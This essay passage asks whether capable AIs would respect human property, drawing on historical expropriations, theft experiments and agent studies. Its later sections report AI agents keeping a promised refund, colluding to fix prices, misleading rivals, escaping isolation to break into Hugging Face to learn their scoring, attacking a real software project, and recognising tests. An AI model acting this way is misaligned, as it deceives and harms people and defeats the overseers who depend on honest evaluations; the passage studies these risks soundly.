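Assadi accepts that British colonists in Tasmania took everything and that doing so may have been rational. He explains this by an enormous gap in technology, which was real, and by the absence of any Tasmanian authority with which the British could negotiate. Several thousand Tasmanians lived on the island when the British settled it in 1803, and by the mid-1830s the government had moved about 200 survivors to nearby Flinders Island. The colonists wanted grassland for their sheep and had convicts for labour, so the Tasmanians had little to offer them except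 the land.

The colonists in Tasmania negotiated with the Aboriginal Tasmanians. In 1830 more than 2,000 soldiers and civilians formed a line across the settled districts to drive the Tasmanians into a peninsula, but captured only two people. The government then came to rely on George Augustus Robinson, who travelled with Tasmanian guides and persuaded most of the remaining bands to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the bands understood this as an agreement. In 1846 a group on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had kept their side of it. George Arthur, the governor during the war, came to believe that the colony had made a fatal error by not making a treaty at the start.

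The Tasmanians could make and keep a bargain, but they had no way to hold the British to it once they had stopped fighting and left their land. Assadi is reassured that humans, unlike ants, could understand an AI's offers, but the Tasmanians' understanding of Robinson's offers did not protect them.

### Governments that took from their own owners

The Bolsheviks seized property from people who had lived under the same courts as they had. After taking power in 1917, they confiscated the great estates, nationalised industry, repudiated the state's debts and sent armed detachments to requisition grain. Output collapsed under this policy, War Communism. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.* gives large-scale industrial output in 1921 as 21 percent of its 1913 level, and agricultural output as 60 percent. Assadi's figures are close to these.

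The seizures did not cause all of this decline. In 1917, before the Bolsheviks had nationalised much of it, large-scale industry was already producing only roughly 77 percent as much as in 1913. That drop made up nearly 30 percent of the eventual decline. During the civil war, enemy armies cut off the coal of the Donbas and the oil of Baku, and foreign powers blockaded the ports. A severe drought followed in 1921. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison's reconstruction of Russia's national income, found that the economy did better in the First World War than historians had thought, and worse in the civil war. More of the collapse therefore happened while the fighting and the seizures coincided, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

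In March 1921 Lenin replaced grain requisitioning with a tax. Peasants could sell whatever remained, and they soon planted more. He also allowed private trade and small workshops. But the state kept the large factories, which employed most industrial workers, and their former shareholders got nothing back. Industrial output still returned to about its prewar level by 1926 or 1927.

Russia might have done even better if it had restored the shareholders, since other countries had grown in the meantime. Still, War Communism suggests that taking the harvest from peasants who have to plant the next one is disastrous, while taking shares can do much less damage. This fits Thompson's model, in which an AI refrains from seizing property only if doing so would reduce its later income. Someone living on dividends would be more like the Russian shareholder than the peasant.

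Japan's government treated an idle class more gently. The samurai had received hereditary stipends as warriors, but in 1873 the government began to conscript an army and no longer needed them to fight. The stipends took up roughly a third of its spending. In 1876 it made the samurai exchange their stipends for bonds worth between five and fourteen years' income. Most of the bonds paid 5 to 7 percent interest, and the largest stipends got the worst terms, so the yearly interest on these bonds ranged from a quarter of the old stipend to 98 percent of it. Inflation then cut the value of the bonds. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

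Japan's samurai lost much of their income but kept a legal claim to the rest, even though the government no longer needed them as soldiers. It still had reasons to pay them, since most of its leaders were samurai themselves and, in 1876, couldn't be sure that the new army would defeat a samurai revolt. Neither reason would help human owners under an AI that had no rivals and no human colleagues.

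Michael Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), using worldwide data going back to 1900, found that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do. He argues that a dictator seizes large estates when the people who keep him in power aren't landowners and few institutions can block him. In Peru, army officers with few ties to the landed families took power in 1968. The next year they seized the big sugar plantations on the coast, among the country's most productive farms. Over about a decade the government took close to half of all farmland, paying largely in bonds that inflation made nearly worthless.

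Albertus and Victor Menaldo studied seizures of land, banks and natural resources in Latin America between 1950 and 2002, and found that dictators who expropriated the old elite on a large scale tended to stay in power longer. They suggest that such a seizure reassures a dictator's supporters, because a ruler who has made enemies of the old elite can't easily abandon them and side with that elite. Assadi expects a seizure to frighten everyone who has something to lose, but robbing humans might instead strengthen trust among the members of an AI coalition.

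### Which owners kept something

| Case | Gap in strength | Shared law beforehand? | What the stronger side wanted | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | Small at first, later huge | Partly, by treaty | Furs early on, then mainly land | About 99% of land |
| Cherokees in the East | Huge | Treaties, federal courts | Land | Nearly all their land |
| Tasmanians | Huge | No | Land | All their land |
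| English lords after 1066 | Large after the revolts | Largely | Land, and soldiers whom Normans could supply | Nearly all their land |
| Indian princes | Large | By treaty | Taxes, order, troops | Some states and revenues |
| Russian shareholders | Large | Yes | Factories | Almost everything |
| Samurai | Uncertain in 1876 | Yes | Lower spending without a war | 2–75% of income, then more through inflation |
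| Peruvian landlords | Large | Yes | Land for its supporters | Close to half of all farmland |

Assadi's examples suggest that strong powers seldom take everything from owners who are still useful or who share a legal system with them. The claim about a shared legal system is weak, because English lords, Russian shareholders and Peruvian landlords all shared one with the people who took their property. Sharing a legal system had more effect on how property was taken, such as by survey, court judgment or bond, than on whether it was taken.

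Owners can lose land even when the new power sincerely promises to respect their titles. When the United States took California from Mexico in 1848, it promised to respect Mexican owners' land, then required them to prove their titles. Officials and courts eventually confirmed about three-quarters of the claims, but this took 17 years on average, and many owners had to sell land to pay their lawyers.

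Owners tended to keep a good part of their property when the stronger side would have lost an ally or a harvest by taking it, or faced a war it might lose. The British would have lost the princes' help, and Lenin was losing the next harvest. Owners often lost nearly everything when the stronger side could run the property equally well without them. Peru's sugar plantations were very useful, but that didn't protect their owners, because the plantations could produce sugar under any owner.

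These cases aren't a random sample, because historians write more about dramatic seizures than about conquests after which most farmers kept their farms. Assadi may well be right that total seizure is rare among conquests in general. Human conquerors also had motives that an AI might lack, such as racial hatred and the wish to settle their own families on the land. An AI without those motives might spare some owners whom human conquerors would have robbed.

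But every one of these conquerors needed other people's labour. Assadi described on AXRP the Mongols' plan to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the country into pasture. In Chinese accounts, Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser, talked the court out of this around 1230 by promising half a million ounces of silver a year in taxes, along with silk and grain. The farmers survived because the Mongols couldn't do the farming themselves, which made the taxes worth more to them than the pasture. An AI that could copy itself and build its own machines wouldn't need those taxes, and might have more use for the land as a site for power stations.

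## How do people and AI agents treat property when no one enforces it?

Economists test how people treat property without enforcement by giving them goods and a way to steal, then changing one rule at a time. The stakes are much smaller than in the Norman Conquest, but nobody can rerun the Conquest to see whether better-armed English lords would have kept their estates. Researchers have more recently run similar experiments on AI agents, and in July 2026 some agents acted against real people's computers and software.

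### Strangers who could steal for nothing

*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) describes a computer economy in which theft cost the thief nothing. Eight people took part in each 67-minute session. Each controlled a field that produced red and blue items and a house that turned items into cash. Two people could earn 30 and 26 cents a period working alone, or 90 and 80 cents if they specialised and traded. Players had to discover for themselves that they could move items into and out of other people's houses, because the instructions didn't mention it.

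Most groups stole heavily and stayed poor. At most about one in six settled on stable rules about who owned what. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, the groups that succeeded organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded everyone that theft hurt them all, and then acted accordingly. In some sessions players could also buy private protection, but on average this made things worse.

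The players spoke of stealing, although the instructions never called anything theft. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, examined the chat logs of this experiment and three related ones, with 480 participants in all. The participants used "steal" and its other forms 397 times in about 175,000 words, about fifty times the rate in ordinary American English. When one group asked a persistent thief why he kept taking their items, he answered "just because" and told them to stop whining. Another group agreed to steal only from its worst thief, and everyone kept to the plan.

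Wilson thinks a property rule grows out of a shared sense of what is wrong, which people feel as resentment when someone takes what they have. If so, the students arrived with part of the solution. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) reports supporting evidence from theft experiments in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Participants from countries with higher trust or a greater sense of safety were initially less likely to steal. AI agents learn from human writing, so they may have some of the same expectations, but they won't necessarily feel bound by them.

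In Kimbrough (2010), *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, groups in five of six sessions found a rule the experimenters hadn't foreseen. Players agreed that houses were off limits and left goods for each other in their fields, where anyone could take them. Taking then became a way to trade. Kimbrough had tried to predict the result with simple software agents, which copied human behaviour well when property was secure. They failed when it wasn't, because they had no way to invent the rule. Once he added the rule as an option, they adopted it and behaved like the humans again.

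Other groups dealt with thieves by leaving them. In *Go West Young Man* (Jaworski and Wilson, 2009), players could move away and form new groups. Theft almost disappeared among those who moved, and they grew much richer, while those who stayed remained poor. Like Thompson's market for theft, leaving depends on having somewhere to go and on thieves needing somebody to rob.

Thieves in these experiments depended on owners to keep producing. The software let only a field's owner run it, so the goods would run out if the owners stopped. There were no idle owners, and nobody could seize a field or a house outright. The experimenters remained in charge, and they could expel anyone who made threats and keep that person's earnings. So even a completely disorderly group lived under an enforcer that protected its means of production.

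### What people count as theft

Wilson also describes an experiment based on the rules of North Atlantic whalers. Groups of six players chased circles around a screen and tried to catch them with lines. If several players caught the same circle, part of its value was lost. For example, two players who caught a 100-cent circle got only 25 cents each.

When the circles were slow and easy to catch, players readily agreed to leave a circle alone once someone else had a line on it. Whalers had followed the same rule for slow whales. For fast, dangerous whales, American whalers used a second rule, under which a marked harpoon gave its owner the whale even if the line had come loose. The players could buy coloured lines that marked a circle in the same way, but they didn't consistently adopt the second rule, even when the circles became fast and hard to catch. Wilson attributes this to people resenting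 the loss of what they already hold much more than missing something they expected to get.

This is discouraging for shareholders, whose claims are much more like a marked harpoon than a whale tied to the boat. The woman with a thousand shares has only a record of what she is owed, and people who would never take her coat might not feel that ignoring that record was stealing.

People may also feel little objection to copying. In an experiment by Joy Buchanan and Wilson, players could resell copies of something another player had created without using up the original. Only one person objected, and in a version with no enforcement nobody used the word "steal". At the rate in the other four experiments, the word would have come up about a dozen times in that much conversation. An AI company's model weights can also be copied without being used up.

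Whether people respect ownership also depends on how much they would lose in a dispute. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had players search for food on a screen and fight over it. When the food lay in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win, much as in the "bourgeois" strategy of the Hawk-Dove game. When food was spread evenly and damaging fights were rare, arriving first gave no advantage. An AI that could take things without a fight would be somewhat like the players with evenly spread food, though they avoided fights because there was food elsewhere, and the AI would avoid them because nobody could stop it.

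### Why talking reduced theft

*Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) used a more controlled experiment to measure how much talking helps. People played in groups of five for 24 periods. In each period, a player divided ten tokens between producing, stealing and protecting property. If everyone only produced, each player would earn 70 units. But a lone thief could put three tokens into production for 39 units and use the other seven to steal 70 more, for a total of 109. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all steal from each other and end up with 39 each.

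Letting the groups chat before the first period and during breaks reduced theft by more than half and spending on private protection by about 70 percent. Economic theory predicts that chat would have no effect, because promises don't change what anyone gains by stealing, and nobody could connect a name in the chat with a player's later actions.

Threats had little to do with this improvement. Chat reduced theft about equally whether or not players could see who was stealing. Groups that talked more about punishing thieves did no better than others, while groups in which more members agreed on a plan without mentioning punishment stole less. Chat also worked better than letting groups set up compulsory funding for protection, as an earlier version of the game did. This is fairly encouraging for human owners, because it suggests that some people will respect property without police or a credible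 threat behind it. But a human pensioner and a superintelligence are much less alike than five students who all have something to lose, so the result may not carry over to them.

Cooperation can also develop when no rule requires or encourages it. In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, many players began by trying to take from others, who could resist, though both sides lost something when they did. Over time, players shifted to giving and receiving voluntarily. Their supplies rose and fell at different times, so a player with plenty today might need help tomorrow. A party that never ran short would not have this reason to give.

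Early experience matters too. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson gave groups different histories before letting them trade with distant villages. Groups that had lived with unenforced property found it harder to build the relationships that this trade required. This fits Assadi's suggestion that AIs that had long earned and saved under human law would keep the habits they formed under it. But the players still had an incentive to trade when the experiment ended, while Assadi's suggestion depends on the habits lasting after AIs are strong enough to ignore that law.

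### Stronger and weaker players

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects, pairing players who started with unequal resources. Each player decided how much to spend on producing and how much on fighting. What they produced went into a common pot, and what they spent on fighting determined each player's share.

The players fought a lot. Their choices were much closer to what theory predicts for selfish players than to what would have earned the pair the most. People who kept the same partner cooperated somewhat more, perhaps because they learned to trust each other. In this game nobody steals a particular item, so the rate of theft is the share of their resources that players put into fighting. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) notes that players in Durham's experiments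 produced less when the rules made fighting more effective.

The poorer player often gained ground on the richer one, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. A poorer player loses little by producing less and can gain a lot from the richer player's output, so it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. In their later chapter on these experiments, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) add that the paradox no longer holds once conflict is decisive enough.

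In a simple version of Hirshleifer's model, decisiveness determines how much a player gains by putting more units into fighting than the other player. A player who puts in twice as many gets twice the other's share when decisiveness is low and sixteen times the other's share when it is high.

| | Starts with | Ends with, low decisiveness | Ends with, high decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 25 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
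| Poorer player | 5 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

The poorer player spends all 5 units on fighting in both cases. When conflict is indecisive, this player ends up with more than they started with. When it is decisive, they lose more than half, even though the richer player spends only about 8 of 25 units on fighting. Weak human owners could hope for the first result in a long struggle against a somewhat stronger AI. Against an AI with decisive force, they would have to expect something worse than the second result, because even in the second case the weaker player can still make the stronger one use up resources on fighting.

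### Giving the job to an enforcer

Duffy and Kim tested what happens when a group gets a government. In each of 30 rounds, ten players chose to be producers or predators, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. In their model, about 77 percent of players should become predators, and the few producers should spend 77 percent of their time defending what they make. Each person then gets about 5 percent of what one undisturbed producer could make. Real groups came fairly close to this, though at first they had more predators and less defence than the model predicted. In a few rounds of one session, everyone was a predator and nobody produced anything.

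In other sessions, an eleventh player acted as the government and set the level of defence for all producers. Predation then disappeared. The producers had to spend about 80 percent of their time on defence, but they kept what they produced in the rest, so each got roughly four times as much as without a government.

The eleventh player, the government, couldn't steal. Duffy and Kim paid it the same as a producer, so it did well only if producers did. They leave the study of a government that pursues its own welfare for later work. Their experiment shows the value of an enforcer whose interests match the owners', but it doesn't test whether a self-interested enforcer would protect property. An AI paid in the same way might be just as useful, but only while someone else controlled its pay.

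In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson let participants pool their resources in groups, as people might if they formed private protection agencies. The groups cooperated no more than individuals did, and may have fought more.

### Nine agents and a sovereign

Running such games with language models costs far less than running them with students. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated society of nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate one unit of food a day. It could farm, offer a trade, rob someone or give something away. An agent facing a robber could resist or submit. If it submitted, the robber could take whatever it wanted from then on, and was supposed to protect the agent from others.

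In all four baseline runs, the agents began by robbing each other and ended up under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues report that peace and trade followed, though no agent ever gave anything away. The researchers compare this sequence to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

The rules produced much of this result. An agent could never take back its submission, and if its superior later submitted to someone else, the agent came under that new superior too, so groups could merge but never split. Subordinates also couldn't refuse when their superior robbed them, so fewer fights didn't mean that anyone's property was safer. Dai and colleagues prompted the agents to be self-interested and to want survival, pleasure, peace and status, and gave each a score for aggressiveness and greed. Changing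 the agents' settings changed the outcomes.

Hunger didn't force the agents to steal either. An agent's harvest was its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so with 10 units of land it grew an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what it ate. The ruler also wasn't much stronger than anyone else. By the fight formula, an agent stronger than about 98 percent of the others would beat an average one only 60 percent of the time. The prompt told agents to submit only if they were sure they would rarely win, yet they all submitted. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how rational agents would respond to power, and better evidence that a weak language model can misjudge its position.

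Later work with other models found more varied results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of five agents share a resource, such as a fishing lake, that would run out if they took too much. Most models used it up, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Like Ahn's students, the agents did better when they could talk. They also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

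*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether agents would set up an enforcer. Agents repeatedly chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group whose members could not, then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Some models reached high levels of cooperation and stayed there. OpenAI's o1 models, built to reason at length before answering, contributed much less. Better reasoning may make an agent quicker to notice that it can gain by letting others contribute, so more capable AIs may not be better at keeping rules that would benefit them all.

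### Agents in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email and trade with one another, but there is no court to hear complaints. Models are scored on how much money they have in the bank at the end.

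In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had earned an average of about $8,000, a record at the time. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided to keep the money. In the Arena it persuaded its three rivals to fix prices and steered them towards expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself. When one rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a markup of up to 75 percent.

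No one enforced the customer's claim to $3.50, and the agent disregarded it. But its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and Andon Labs noticed signs that it knew it was in a simulation. An agent that cheats in a simulation won't necessarily cheat in real transactions. Different instructions might also have made it deal honestly, but that would protect customers only if the people writing the instructions wanted an honest agent.

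The price fixing may matter more for human owners, because the agents could reach an agreement that benefited all of them at the expense of customers who weren't part of it. The same agent also misled its partners, so the agreement didn't depend on general honesty. But Vending-Bench gives agents no way to take over a rival's machine, so it can't show whether they would respect one another's property if they could seize it.

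### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

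The agents targeted the computers of a real company, Hugging Face, because its systems held something that would help them get a test result. They had no quarrel with the company and no other use for its assets. Similarly, an AI might have a use for a shareholder's electricity regardless of who she is.

The attack also suggests that many agents can coordinate without anyone planning it. Grace expected agents to report plots against a minority, but some 500 agents stayed out of this one and it still went ahead. However, none of the agents had savings that a precedent could endanger, so they lacked the reason for restraint that Grace and Assadi rely on. The agents presumably also had much more in common than a society of AIs from rival companies would.

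In another case that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it doesn't show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. In October the institute reported that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and uninvolved person didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

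A model can therefore know that it shouldn't interfere with someone's property and still do so. This is a problem for law-following AI, which has to act on the law as well as explain it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which may mean better training helps. They also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

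Neither the students nor the agents had decisive force. The students still lived in a world with police, and people could shut the agents down. The agents also lost whatever they had earned when their tasks ended, so they had no long-term reason to protect a property system. An AI with lasting goals and investments of its own might be much more careful to respect property, unless it also held decisive force. Researchers could give agents lasting accounts and see whether they steal less, but they can't safely give an agent decisive force. If they instead tried to make an agent believe it had such force, it might guess that it was in a test.

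## Could owners lose their wealth while the law is still obeyed?

An AI could leave human owners with very little without stealing anything. A woman with a thousand shares could stay on the share register and win every lawsuit she deserved to win, while taxes, new share issues and bad contracts moved the value of her shares to others. Henry George, an American journalist, recommended something similar for landowners in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). "We may safely leave them the shell, if we take the kernel," he wrote. He meant that the government could tax away the rent and let the owners go on calling the land theirs, so it had no need to confiscate the land.

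### A levy that AIs can afford

Suppose a family owns a plot next to a power station and earns $30,000 a year by farming it. AIs could earn $200,000 a year there, after costs, by running servers. The legislature then charges every owner of such a plot $50,000 a year. An AI that owns one still keeps $150,000 a year, but the family loses $20,000 a year if it keeps farming.

The family can still lease the plot to an AI. If several AIs bid for it, the rent will approach $200,000 and the family will keep almost $150,000, far more than it made from farming. A moderate levy therefore drives people off their land without taking most of its value, while a heavier levy also takes most of the value. The sale prices below assume that buyers want a yearly return of 5 percent.

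| Yearly levy | Family's income if it farms | Family's income if it leases to an AI | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30,000 | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |
| $50,000 | −$20,000 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 |
| $190,000 | −$160,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | −$170,000 | $0 | $0 |

A tax based on the most profitable use of a property could push people out of homes they had fully paid for. The space inside a city flat might hold several hundred server racks, and owners who live there can't lease it out to pay the tax without moving out.

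AIs that wrote such a law would have to pay the levy too, but they could return the money to one another. Suppose the government collects $200,000 from each of ten plots, nine owned by AIs and one by the family, and shares the $2 million equally among owners who do productive work. The law doesn't mention humans, but if only the nine AIs qualify, each gets back about $222,000 and ends up about $22,000 ahead. The family loses everything its plot could earn.

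On AXRP, Assadi dismissed the fear that AIs would want people's bodies for their matter, since most of the matter humans control is elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a property tax could apply to almost everything worth having. Owners have some protection under his argument about precedent, because an AI whose servers will soon be out of date has reason to oppose a tax that only AIs with the best machines can pay. But a legislature can raise a tax a little every year, and it is hard to say which increase should alarm anyone.

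### Rules on who may own what

Since 2008, a company co-owned by two American billionaires has bought 25 properties in Dunster, a community of about 240 people in British Columbia. In *A tiny BC farming town's fight against billionaire speculators*, Hall (2026) reports that almost all of the 16 homes among them are vacant and that residents want restrictions on foreign ownership of farmland. Human shareholders in an AI economy would also be absentee owners of places they had no part in running.

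Some ownership rules force current owners to sell, while others apply only to future purchases. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it. In January 2026 a group of mostly American investors took control in a deal that Vice President Vance had valued at about $14 billion, though many analysts had thought the business was worth far more. ByteDance had little bargaining power because it faced a deadline and could sell only to buyers the government would accept.

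A rule can also exclude people without naming them. In 1913 California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland, which in practice meant mainly Japanese immigrants. A future law might require the owner of every data centre to respond to an alarm within a tenth of a second. No human could comply, so the law would exclude human owners even if lawmakers passed it for safety.

The law may also stop recognising a kind of claim altogether. Between about 1750 and 1850, the British Parliament passed some 4,000 acts enclosing common land. Villagers with a legal right to use the commons usually got something in exchange, but cottagers who had grazed a cow there only by custom often got nothing. Defenders of enclosure make a good economic argument, that farms produced more afterwards and most people eventually became much richer, but the cottagers still lost their grazing.

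### Bargains with a more capable party

Native Americans lost much of their land even after they had individual titles to it. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into family plots, which the government was to hold in trust for 25 years so that the owners couldn't sell them or lose them over unpaid taxes. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent. Many of the new owners soon sold their land cheaply or fell behind on the taxes. By 1934 about 27 million acres, two-thirds of the land individuals had received, had passed to other people by sale. Fraud was common, but buyers often got the land legally.

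An AI might offer a shareholder an income for life in return for her shares, under a contract thousands of pages long. She could hire a second AI to read it, but she would need some way of knowing that it was on her side. Courts can set aside a bargain that rests on fraud or undue influence, and they scrutinize deals between a guardian and a ward especially closely. But they can only help if someone notices that the bargain was unfair and the judge understands why.

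She could also lose money without signing anything, if her company's directors sold new shares for less than they were worth. If the company has a million shares worth $100 each, her thousand are worth $100,000. The directors then sell nine million new shares to outside investors. If they charge $100 each, her fraction of the company falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, but her shares keep their value because the company now has the investors' money. If they charge only $10, a company worth $100 million takes in $90 million, so each of the ten million shares is worth $19 and her thousand are worth $19,000.

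She could sue under present law, and directors who had sold the shares to themselves would have to justify the sale. Her case would be weaker if the buyers were independent and an expert had advised the board in a report that $10 was fair. A board of AIs could produce a report justifying almost any share price, and perhaps no human judge could find the mistake in it.

### Managers whom owners can't supervise

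In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means reported that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest nonfinancial American companies, because the shareholders were too numerous and scattered to direct them. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, recall that the political theorist James Burnham predicted in 1941 that this trend would lead to the means of production passing to the state, which would entrust them to managers, while any remaining capitalists played golf in Florida.

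Burnham was wrong about the United States, where shareholders are still collecting dividends 85 years later. Managers who neglected shareholders risked a takeover, and many managers owned shares themselves. For the past forty years, the same people have held the best jobs and received much of the income from capital, but Milanović and Gilman think this is ending. If AIs take over those jobs, company owners will no longer have much in common with whoever runs their companies.

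An AI manager could obey the law and still pay a company's owners very little. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped his company's special dividends because he wanted to cut prices and build a huge new plant. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued, and in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made the company pay out about $19 million. But the court let Ford build the plant because judges are not business experts. An AI that always had a good plan for reinvesting the profits could probably rely on the same deference for a very long time.

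According to *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, owners will also find it harder to prove what they own, or to check that they receive what they are due, as false information becomes easier to produce. They could hire AI auditors, but would then need a reason to trust them.

### How the aristocrats lost their position

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks human owners could decline as Europe's landed aristocrats did. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government. They were well placed to make the large investments that industry needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. The change was violent in many countries but peaceful in many others.

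According to Millidge, the new wealth was in factories and railways, and landowners couldn't buy a share of everything because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had trouble investing in. The people who ran those firms also knew far more about them than investors did. Millidge adds that if owners let just 1 percent of the economy's value go to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. Mowshowitz similarly expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property.

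Owners can keep a valid legal claim to their property while their share of the economy shrinks. That happened to Britain's aristocrats, who also lost the power to decide how the state treated what they still had. In the 1870s, fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) traces the aristocrats' fall. Cheap American grain reduced the rents they collected, and in 1884 Parliament gave many farm workers the vote. In 1894 it introduced a duty on estates at death, with a top rate of 8 percent.

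In 1909 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected a budget that raised estate duty and taxed land. Two general elections followed, and the king agreed to create hundreds of new lords if the old ones kept resisting. In 1911 the Lords gave up their veto over taxes by 131 votes to 114. The top rate of the duty reached 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. A family that paid 80 percent at two deaths in a row would keep 4 percent of its estate.

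The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated in *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. He thought land had probably not changed owners so fast since the Norman Conquest, when William's followers took the English lords' land without paying for it. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that Thompson had greatly overestimated the sales. But even if Thompson was right, the sellers in 1918–1921 received a market price.

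Some of Millidge's critics reply that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Evidence from England partly supports them. Landowners there could avoid estate duty by giving property to their children several years before they died. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that wealth persisted strongly from one generation to the next, despite the taxes. Not all of these families were aristocrats, but the result suggests that rich owners can stay rich despite a good deal of hostile legislation, though taxes might be harder to avoid if AI systems collected them.

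Looking only at titled families who are rich today leaves out the ones who lost everything. In the Nord department of France, the historian Georges Lefebvre found that nobles held 22 percent of the land in 1789 and 12 percent in 1802, after the revolutionary government had confiscated and sold the estates of those who fled. In 1919 Estonia's elected assembly expropriated nearly all of the country's large estates, most of which belonged to Baltic German nobles, and the state later paid the owners a small fraction of what the estates were worth. So Millidge's idea of a peaceful decline fits Britain much better than France or the Baltic.

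Another reply is that human owners would have help the aristocrats never had. If developers learn to build AIs that faithfully serve their owners, people who hold half the capital will also have half the managers and workers, all devoted to their interests. An eighteenth-century duke with factory managers that loyal might have done very well. Such AIs would largely answer Millidge's point about managers, though building them is a hard technical problem. They would help less with taxes, because loyal managers would not have restored the aristocrats' veto over taxation.

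### When owners no longer matter

In June 2026 a related argument began over whether the state would bother with taxes at all. Fernando Borretti addressed *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) to people who hope that shares in an AI company will protect them once machines do all the work. Kulveit had mocked this hope in a joke that Mowshowitz quotes. In the joke, people at the first level of "cope" believe that their labour will always be valuable, and people at the second believe the same of their shares, because private property "will always be sacred and human".

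Borretti pictures a pyramid. AIs and robots at the bottom do all the work, and the state at the top enforces property rights. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders, whom neither the AIs nor the state needs. The old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but machines can plan and fight wars. In this scenario, a serious war comes and the government demands the shareholders' planes and factories. When they sue, the government arrests them and takes their assets. The next day, generals and members of Congress make up the board of the arms company Raytheon, and the AI running the company continues to build missiles.

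*Against the permanent underclass* similarly argues that owners who wanted to become a permanent elite would have to protect private property, keep a monopoly on violence and keep the computers running, and that it isn't clear how they would do this.

Borretti considers the objection that countries with secure property do better. He replies that this is because people won't work or invest if they expect the state to rob them. An obedient AI, he argues, would keep working even after a seizure, as bees do after a beekeeper takes the honey. Henry Thompson's model has much the same implication for idle owners. Borretti admits that an economy in which humans still had useful work might outperform one run by AIs alone, and says he would welcome a rigorous argument that this is likely.

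Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objected that Borretti treats capital as the only variable and ignores law, democracy and institutions. The objection has some historical support. In April 1944, US soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office because he had defied a wartime labour order. The shareholders had no army to defend their property, but they still owned the company when the government handed it back the following year.

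Borretti could answer that in 1944 the government needed the cooperation of millions of people who would have noticed a confiscation, and that AI would remove that need. He does discuss the rule of law, so Krier's charge isn't quite fair. But he explains it almost entirely by its usefulness to production. In his own scenario, the state taxes the AI economy and pays welfare to the unemployed, who are no more useful than the shareholders, so something other than usefulness must keep those payments going. If it is votes, the state still answers to voters, and shareholders have more to fear from them than from the generals.

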